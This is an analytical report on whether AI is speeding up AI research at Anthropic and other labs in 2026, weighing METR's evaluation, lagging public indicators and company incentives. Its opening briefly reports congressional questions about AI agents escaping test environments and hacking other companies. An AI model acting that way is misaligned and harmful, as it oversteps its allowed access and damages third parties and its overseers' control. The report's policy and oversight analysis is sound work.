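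Legal compulsion would remove a company's power to withhold information. The journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would oblige it to hand over documents or testify. Mowshowitz agrees, and wants Congress to see METR's full report along with whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know. So far members of Congress have mostly made requests, which a company can answer as vaguely as it likes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 51 members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August to ask how AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, went further in October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding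 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

A subpoena has drawbacks. Every extra reader makes it more likely that research secrets leak to competitors or foreign governments, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting. A subpoena could also make the documents less honest. In a version meant for few readers, Anthropic's staff wrote that they might plausibly have passed a factor of two. If they expected a congressional committee to read the next version, lawyers would probably review such a statement beforehand. Congress might not learn much from the raw material. METR's specialists spent eleven weeks with the data and could ask researchers what the numbers meant, yet they still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace believable. A committee would do better to obtain METR's unredacted report, which already includes an interpretation, and to question METR's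 specialists in a closed session.

The US government has meanwhile given itself a different kind of access through a June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued in October that the result works like licensing. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July 1.

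This access is poorly suited to detecting a takeoff because it depends on release. If a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, the 30 days never begin, even though that model is the one most likely to be speeding up research. The access also does little to inform the public. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so officials might know more than voters, who would have to trust both the officials and the company. A rule that applied when a company first let its staff use a model, and that covered research metrics as well as the model, would work better, though companies would object that it exposes their secrets earlier and more often.

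### Why insiders' warnings did not close the gap

Anthropic's leaders had been giving warnings well before November. The company published previously unreported internal data on how much Claude contributes to its work. In September Amodei named the use of AI to build the next generation of AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have taken such warnings as a sign of what the companies knew privately.

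Some warnings of a takeoff contained no secret information. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) explained in May why he believed that a takeoff towards fully automated AI research was happening. He did not expect it to be complete in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its own successor from start to finish, at least as a demonstration with a smaller model. He wrote that his reasoning came mainly from public information, so outsiders could look at the same papers and benchmarks and disagree with him. His position inside Anthropic therefore gave them little reason to defer to him.

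Anthropic's formal statements were also milder than its leaders' speeches. Readers could judge how worried the company was from either Amodei's call for a slowdown in September or the line about a factor of two a month earlier. Many people also suspect that AI companies talk up their technology for commercial reasons, so they treat even a sincere warning from a chief executive as weak evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic and had not expected to find much acceleration, so the same conclusion was stronger evidence when METR reached it.

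The insiders had no firm number either. McCandlish said in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." Such a warning could hardly change the mind of someone like Greenblatt, who already believed AI was speeding up research and disagreed with the companies only about the amount. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, but this was the company's own estimate and appeared only six weeks before METR's.

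## Public indicators that lag behind

People who cannot see a company's internal data have to rely on public measures, nearly all of which change only some time after the thing they are meant to reveal. If AI speeds up research inside a company, outsiders can test the resulting models only after release, and productivity rises only after other firms have changed how they work. The delays below are rough guesses.

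| Measure | What has to happen before it moves | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark indices | The company releases the model and testers run it | A few months |
| Time horizons | The same, and evaluators have tasks hard enough for the model | A few months or more |
| Revenue | Customers try the model and pay for it | Three to nine months |
| Published discoveries | People apply the model to a problem, check the result and disclose it | Months, or never |
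| Employment | Employers change whom they hire | A year or more |
| Productivity and GDP | Firms reorganize, and statisticians collect and revise the data | Years |

### Benchmark indices

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Because a flexible curve can fit past data without predicting later data, Epoch AI fitted the curves to early data and scored them mainly on how well they predicted the following six months.

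On every measure except WeirdML, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did better than a single straight line. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted about as well as the two lines. So progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but the data could not distinguish a single change of pace from an ongoing acceleration.

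WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

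Epoch AI later updated its index with data up to September 1. Since September 2024 the record score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, set the last record, at 162.5. No model released in the next twelve weeks beat it, and by then the trend line had reached 165. The shortfall is small enough to be chance. Still, when METR began examining Anthropic in August, progress on the best-known public index looked slightly slow, if anything.

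Anthropic's models show a different trend on the same index. Their scores rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year from there to Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. Ending the comparison at Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored a point lower, reduces the ratio to 1.4. These estimates are crude because they use only the endpoints, and each score has a margin of roughly 3 points either way.

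*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measuring acceleration on any index requires a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. AI capability has no such scale. Stretching the top of an index can turn a straight line into an accelerating curve, and nobody can say which version is right.

### Time horizons and saturation

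METR reports time horizons in hours, which are easier to understand than index points, but equal proportional increases are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed much of that easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. If Fithian is right, METR's chart exaggerates progress in those years and understates how much progress has sped up since.

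Estimating a horizon also requires tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which took people about 30 hours. Its successes showed that its horizon was at least several hours, but it failed too few tasks to show where its ability ended, so METR's estimate of about 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

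A test is saturated when it has run out of hard tasks, and on an ordinary test the scores then bunch together. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Someone who followed only MMLU might conclude that progress had stopped, while someone who followed only the central estimates of time horizons might have seen a sudden leap in February. Neither test could measure the newest models well enough to support those conclusions.

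The remedy is to add harder tasks, which are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the top of the interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

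The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

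In November Kinniment and colleagues published new estimates based on a set of tasks that included much longer ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, down from about four. That means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of eightfold, a difference that could be mostly rounding. Like Epoch AI's index, the horizons of public models show fast, fairly steady progress in 2026 and no clear second acceleration. The new tasks also tested judgement, and the models did much worse on that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

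### How long a doubling can stay hidden

Even a test that never saturated would take time to reveal a change of pace. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, the rate suddenly doubles, and each model's score has an error of 4 points. After t years the newest model is 15t points above the old trend. A common rule is to wait until the gap exceeds twice the error, here 8 points, because chance alone rarely produces a gap that large. That takes 8/15 of a year, or about six and a half months.

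If the company also releases each model three months after its staff start using it, outsiders wait nine and a half months. By then the company has made 19 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Smaller speed-ups take much longer to detect:

| Speed-up | Months until the excess passes 8 points | With a three-month release delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 21 | 24 |
| 2 times | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 times | 3.2 | 6.2 |

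These speed-ups are the low, central and high figures that METR found believable for Anthropic. At the low end, people who watch only public scores could reasonably disagree for two years.

More models would help only a little, because they take many of the same tests, so their errors are not independent, and the old trend is itself uncertain. If a new model came out every month with an independent error, a line fitted through all of them would reveal a doubling of the pace with the fifth model. A single model 8 points above the trend is also weak evidence of a new pace, because one unusually large training run could produce the same jump, so careful observers would wait for at least one more release.

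### Revenue

Revenue is Todd's favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In the spring of 2026 he added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

Much of this apparent acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Suppose Anthropic starts with a fifth of the total and keeps growing 10-fold a year, while OpenAI keeps growing 3.5-fold. The total grows 4.8-fold in the first year. Anthropic then has 42% of it, so the total grows 6.2-fold in the second year, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

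Anthropic's revenue did grow faster in early 2026, roughly tripling in three months. That is an annual rate of 81-fold, and Todd thought there were not enough chips to sustain it. He proposed watching the company's growth once it earns most of the industry's revenue. If it still grows about 10-fold a year, the whole industry will have accelerated, but if it slows to OpenAI's rate, its earlier growth came mostly from taking market share.

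Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips, which could change before revenue does. The price has usually fallen by about 30% a year as chips improve, but when he wrote, it had just risen by 30% in four months. A chip that rents for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten copies of a model at the level of GPT-5. If those copies could do a professional's work, companies should bid the price up towards a professional's wage of about $50 an hour. A 30% rise falls far short of that, and a temporary shortage of chips could explain it.

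### Published discoveries

If AI were speeding up research in general, people should be publishing more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, August 2026) checked public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for a change in slope around January 2026.

The sharpest change was in cybersecurity, where people reported many more vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws that an attacker could exploit:

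| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

In the records, 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, are attributed to AI, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 are. The count may have risen simply because people are spending far more on the search. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. Harm has also grown more slowly than the count. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had used, although exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

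Mathematics probably accelerated, but this is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more results. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the same server did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that output per author grew mostly because teams became larger.

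Lists of famous open problems avoid this difficulty but contain few problems. In 2026 METR found three that mathematicians had solved with AI, including the Jacobian conjecture, and called this weak evidence. It judged the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward, too sparse to reveal a trend, because mathematicians had solved only one since 2000. That list looked uninformative in August, but by December AI had solved a second problem on it, Navier–Stokes, which was a striking sign of progress.

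Algorithms are the field most relevant to whether a takeoff has begun, because AI researchers are trying to find better ones. METR tracked seven series in this field and saw no clear acceleration. Stockfish, the chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gain is attributed to AI. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI made five contributions, which account for a fairly small part of the total progress. The record in a contest to compress a fixed body of text has not changed since October 2023.

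METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known results for all five optimization problems they tried. Secrecy is one explanation. An AI company gains little by publishing a more efficient way to train models, and Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Fable 5 will help people who are developing leading language models. But secrecy does not explain why results in the public contests improved so little, since anyone can enter them and people had spent a great deal of AI time on the language-model contest. METR's result is therefore some evidence that the AI models available by August were not yet very good at improving algorithms that people had already optimized heavily.

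### Employment, productivity and GDP

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve, found small and somewhat mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. The paper relied mostly on analysis completed in June. The economists expect most of the transition to come later, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

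Productivity, the value that workers produce per hour, is even harder to interpret. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated that it grew about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the opposite view, that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from AI after a costly period of learning to use it. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put measured growth at roughly 2.5% but argued that it does not look like a technology boom after adjusting for how intensively firms used workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise probably has causes that predate generative AI. If economists cannot agree on whether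 productivity accelerated last year, observers cannot learn much from the figures about what happened inside Anthropic this autumn.

So far AI has raised GDP mainly by increasing spending, not by making workers more productive. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of building data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in them was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that the United States imports 75% of what this extra investment buys, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production. The full simulation gives about the same gain. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the gain to 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

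These gains would have been much the same if the data centres had stood idle. Furman left out any productivity gain from AI itself, and calls the signs of one "debatable and not large". By his model, if the building boom and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the following year would be about half a percentage point lower. GDP growth could therefore fall while AI research was speeding up, or rise while AI research had stalled.

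Official statistics also have trouble recording improvements in AI. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) summarizes a paper in which the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy. After adjusting for quality, they find that its output grew by about 2,600% a year. Even an enormous improvement in such a small sector hardly changes the national total, which values AI services at the prices customers pay.

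### Dating an event after it has happened

The United States also dates its recessions in retrospect. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research waits until the data are clear before deciding when each one began and ended. In December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. By then the country had been through a year of recession, including the worst of the financial crisis. That recession ended in June 2009, and the committee took 15 months to confirm it. The committee announced the start of the 2001 recession in November 2001, the month it later chose as the recession's end.

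The committee has decades of comparable data and many earlier recessions to learn from. People trying to date a takeoff have neither, and they have no committee whose decision both sides would accept.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers and AI were about to cause explosive growth, several economic trends should shift first. Productivity growth should rise, owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income as machines replace workers, and information technology should make up a growing share of all capital. He compared these predictions with the data available at the time and concluded that a singularity was not near.

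Nordhaus's tests suit a singularity that spreads through the economy over decades. They would give little warning of a software-only singularity, which could run for a year inside a few companies before it changed how national income is divided. Some could also give a false alarm, because a data-centre boom raises information technology's share of investment whether or not AI research has sped up.

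### What an unchanged indicator shows

An unchanged indicator is strong evidence against a takeoff only if a takeoff would probably have changed it by now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GDP has a 99.5% chance of looking normal if no takeoff has begun and a 99% chance if one began six months ago. The likelihood ratio is almost 1, so normal GDP should hardly change anyone's mind about a takeoff that recent. If GDP would have only a 20% chance of looking normal five years into a takeoff, seeing it look normal cuts the odds that one began five years ago to about a fifth. Normal GDP in 2026 is therefore good evidence against a takeoff that began years ago and has already transformed the economy, but almost no evidence about one that began last winter.

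METR's series on algorithms are more informative. Say they had a 60% chance of staying on trend after a takeoff began and a 95% chance otherwise. If they stayed on trend, someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that a takeoff had begun should lower that to about 39%. Someone who thinks companies hide most of their discoveries would put the 60% figure higher and lower their estimate less.

Epoch AI's index makes it very unlikely that the whole industry's pace doubled by October 2025 in a way that quickly reached public models. If the pace had doubled that month, and companies had released their models three months after using them internally, the record score in early September 2026 would have been near 174, about 9 points above the trend line. It was 162.5. The index is much weaker evidence about Anthropic, which had been behind the industry's leaders and could speed up for months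 without setting a record. It also doesn't cover unreleased models, and its data end before GPT-6 Astra.

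## Incentives to exaggerate or play down acceleration

Most public measures take months or years to change, so in the meantime people judge whether a takeoff has begun partly by what interested parties tell them. Many listeners reasonably discount those statements, but they usually assume that AI companies exaggerate. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic also had strong reasons to play acceleration down.

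### Why a company might exaggerate

Money is the most obvious incentive. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It needs much more. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that leases and other contracts already committed the company to $900 billion of spending, mostly on computing. The company itself sold about 956 million of the shares, so each extra dollar in the offering price brought in almost $1 billion.

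Acceleration was also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus, which describes its business and risks to possible shareholders, as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

When Anthropic reports that Claude has made its own engineers much faster, it is also advertising Claude to other companies that employ engineers.

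A company can benefit as much from warning about its AI as from boasting about it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. Politicians are also more likely to consult a company they believe is close to something dangerous. Amodei also proposes laws requiring outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic already has, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Rules modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would be easier for it to follow than for its rivals.

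### Why the same company might play it down

Regulation is the main risk for a company that convinces people its AI research is accelerating. Ortutay reports that before the flotation, some investors were nervous about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress next year and about growing public hostility to AI. A company that says its research is running ahead of its safety work makes both more likely.

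Investors may also dislike acceleration for commercial reasons. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) describes a worry that faster research will lower AI prices so quickly that the companies doing it will not keep the value they create. It adds that faster research may bring new safety limits that slow the business.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the company a further incentive to play down acceleration, because crossing the acceleration threshold commits it to expensive work. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) lists ambitious security research, systematic checks of how models behave, and internal testing able to find more ways around the safeguards than all the outside hackers in its established reward programmes combined. The company also wants to keep its methods from rivals, which is why it redacted METR's report.

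In one case, outsiders could check whether the company had exaggerated or played down acceleration. In METR's view, the public version of the company's August risk report understated it, which made the company look comfortably short of its own threshold. One case can't establish a habit, but here a company that many people suspect of hype played down its acceleration.

A company can also exaggerate one thing and play down another in the same document. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI quite a lot while promising investors recursive self-improvement. People who sell shares in an AI company want buyers to think its research is both fast and safe.

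### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information, but it carries less as the speaker's interests move further from the listener's. If their interests are far enough apart, a sensible listener learns nothing from it.

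A costly signal is an action that would be harder or more expensive for someone who was bluffing. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the example of a degree. If able people find a degree easier to earn, employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. An action that is equally hard or expensive for honest and dishonest people does not help anyone tell them apart.

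Suppose that a company's claim of acceleration is false. Let G be what the company gains if people believe the claim, p the chance that someone exposes it, and F the penalty if they do. Leaving conscience aside, the company makes the false claim only if

G > p·F

A negative G can stop a company from lying, because the claim would hurt the company even if everyone believed it. A large p·F can also stop it, because someone is likely to catch the lie and punish it. So a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when someone can punish the speaker if it is false. A vague statement fails the second test, because p is close to zero when nobody can say what would make the statement wrong.

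The threat of punishment for false announcements can greatly change how much a listener should believe an announcement. Suppose 80% of companies whose research had doubled in speed would announce it. If 60% of other companies would falsely announce a doubling, the likelihood ratio is 1.3, and someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 30% should move to only 36% after an announcement. If the threat of punishment cuts that 60% to 10%, the ratio is 8 and the same person should move to 77%.

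The rule tests whether speakers believe what they say, but an honest company can still be wrong about its own speed, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest.

### The prospectus

Zinner compares three different accounts of acceleration that Anthropic gave in about two weeks. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own policy. On November 10 it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called that assessment uncertain.

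Anthropic's statements about acceleration in its prospectus can be read as promotion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the November 2 version, sceptics will point out that a prospectus is advertising as well as disclosure. Anthropic had also published on acceleration close to an earlier step towards its listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, on how much Claude was speeding up its work. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Investors did not seem to mind the November disclosures, and paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had earlier proposed.

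On the other reading, the company was being candid against its own interests. It told possible shareholders that it had missed an acceleration in its own research, which it had little reason to publicize. It also accepted that it had reached a threshold that brings expensive obligations, weeks before the start of a new Congress that might regulate it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that wanted to excite investors would probably have issued a press release.

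Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a flotation can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the offering documents without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue. With 980 million shares on sale, every $10 fall in the share price caused by a misstatement could cost Anthropic up to $9.8 billion. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, so they had reason to check each sentence.

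This protects readers less than it seems to, because Anthropic's determination rests on a forecast, and judges are often lenient about forecasts that come with specific warnings. The determination also appears in a discussion of risks, where the law mainly punishes companies for leaving dangers out. A shareholder who lost money would struggle to argue that a warning had tricked them into buying. Lawyers therefore add warnings freely. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) reports 90 pages of them, including a warning about "existential risk to humanity".

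The words "may imminently meet" are weak evidence, since a cautious lawyer would want them in the document whether or not the threshold was close. The change from "may" to "have" is much better evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had kept describing privacy failures as a possible risk after its staff had found one, and in 2021 a US appeals court revived a shareholder lawsuit over this. Since that ruling, a company that has privately decided it has crossed a threshold has good reason to stop writing that it might. The most likely explanation for the November 10 wording is that Anthropic's leaders had concluded the threshold was met. Outsiders still can't tell whether the forecast behind that conclusion is any good, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

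### Amodei's call to slow down

The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is harder to judge. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

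In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was unimpressed by Anthropic's call for a slowdown. He observed that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays ahead. Amodei partly concedes this by offering coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that, apart from hosting evaluators, it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

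The warning also carried a risk for the company, because its head told the public two months before the share sale that its technology might advance faster than its ability to control it. Pressure from staff may also have mattered. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety days earlier, and a company that competes for worried researchers has to show them that it shares their concern. That motive is self-interested but has little to do with impressing investors.

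The essay's claim about acceleration named no figure, so Amodei could have made it almost as easily if it were false. He also wrote in November that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If true, those sacrifices are evidence of its commitment, but a company could easily claim them falsely, so readers need to see the particular decisions. The commitment to admit evaluators is stronger evidence than either claim, because a company inventing its acceleration would risk exposure by letting specialists look at its records. Anthropic reduced that risk by keeping the right to redact, but METR's published conclusions still supported Amodei's claim about acceleration.

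Supporting a slowdown soon became legally risky. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had all quickly endorsed the idea on social media. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers regard the leaders' public support as an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had already written in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's help, and he had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption.

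The suit turns the self-interested reading into a legal claim. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less without losing customers to the others, and customers get worse products for their money. But social media posts that agree with an essay are weak evidence of such an agreement. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a conspiracy claim needs facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. American law also generally lets companies jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would reduce competition.

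The lawsuit doesn't make the executives' warnings much more credible. It makes it riskier to call for a slowdown, but the added risk is the same whether or not AI research is accelerating, so it fails Spence's condition. It could also make later statements less informative. Executives who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read everything they write about the pace of progress will write less or write more vaguely.

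### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI has made both the boldest claims about a takeoff and some of the most modest measurements. Altman announced that the singularity had arrived but gave no rate or threshold that could prove him wrong. The announcement could help OpenAI with investors, customers and recruits, and the company would face almost no penalty if it was false. He had also said much the same thing a year earlier, so he would probably have said it in July whether or not research had just sped up, which makes the announcement very weak evidence of a speedup.

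OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up to keep its best models is more informative. Tadepalli calculates that the answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure weakens the chief executive's account, so promotion is a poor explanation for it. But a low figure would suit a company that wanted to look harmless to regulators.

OpenAI cannot yet be compared more closely with Anthropic. Ortutay reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public until next year, so it has not yet had to describe its acceleration in a public document that shareholders could sue over. False statements to private investors can also lead to lawsuits, but outsiders rarely see what those investors were told. If OpenAI files a prospectus, any difference between its risk section and Altman's interviews will be worth examining.

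### Evaluators, safety groups, chip makers and sceptics

Everyone else who comments on a takeoff has interests too. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models. An evaluator that offends a company may lose that access, which is a reason to be gentle. Donors who worry about AI may prefer dramatic findings, which is a reason to be harsh. It isn't clear which incentive is stronger, so METR's statements are best judged individually. METR risked its access when it wrote that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and when it criticized the redactions. It also reported that most of the relevant researchers, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed its threshold by mid-July, a less dramatic finding than donors might have preferred. These statements deserve extra weight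 because they went against METR's interests.

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisor away because it dislikes a report, and evaluators who work at a company's invitation lack that protection. They may also grow sympathetic to the colleagues they see every day. Amodei wants governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators as well. If the law also covered who appoints them, it would largely protect them from being sent away, but they could still grow too sympathetic to the company's staff.

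Safety groups raise money and win attention by arguing that AI is dangerous, so one more warning from them is weak evidence, while a concession that weakens their case is stronger evidence. In February, the AI Futures Project reported that progress was running well behind its *AI 2027* scenario, which was embarrassing for a group known mainly for that scenario. That makes its switch to shorter forecasts in November more believable than the same switch would be from a group that had only ever reported acceleration.

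Chip makers gain when people expect demand for AI to grow, and Ortutay describes Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, as one of the industry's biggest cheerleaders. But chip makers have no such interest in promoting a software-only singularity, which would not need more chips. A chip maker's optimistic sales forecast is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff. If a chip maker admitted that its customers were getting by with fewer chips, that would be much stronger evidence.

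Sceptical authors rarely have shares to sell, but their readers come to them for a particular view, and an author who has argued for years that AI companies sell hype will find it awkward to announce that one of them was right. Some have made themselves easier to check. Naam made predictions in October, so he risks embarrassment if he ignores a result he had said would matter. Tadepalli publicly changed his mind about METR's report when most people around him were moving the other way. Authors who never say what would change their minds risk as little by doubting a takeoff as Altman does by expressing confidence in one.

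## How parties and interest groups respond now

Americans hear about AI's progress mostly from people who gain by exaggerating it or playing it down, but they have not split sharply by party. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too fast. The gap between the parties is modest but growing, which could be an early stage of sorting, in which people's answers to a factual question come to match those of their party or interest group. It is hard to be sure, because pollsters mostly ask how people feel about AI and hardly ever ask whether they think it is speeding up its own development.

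### Worry about AI and belief in a takeoff

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, shortly after Amodei's call to slow down. They found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

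Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days later, covered policy preferences as well as feelings about AI. It found that 30% of respondents wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. It also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

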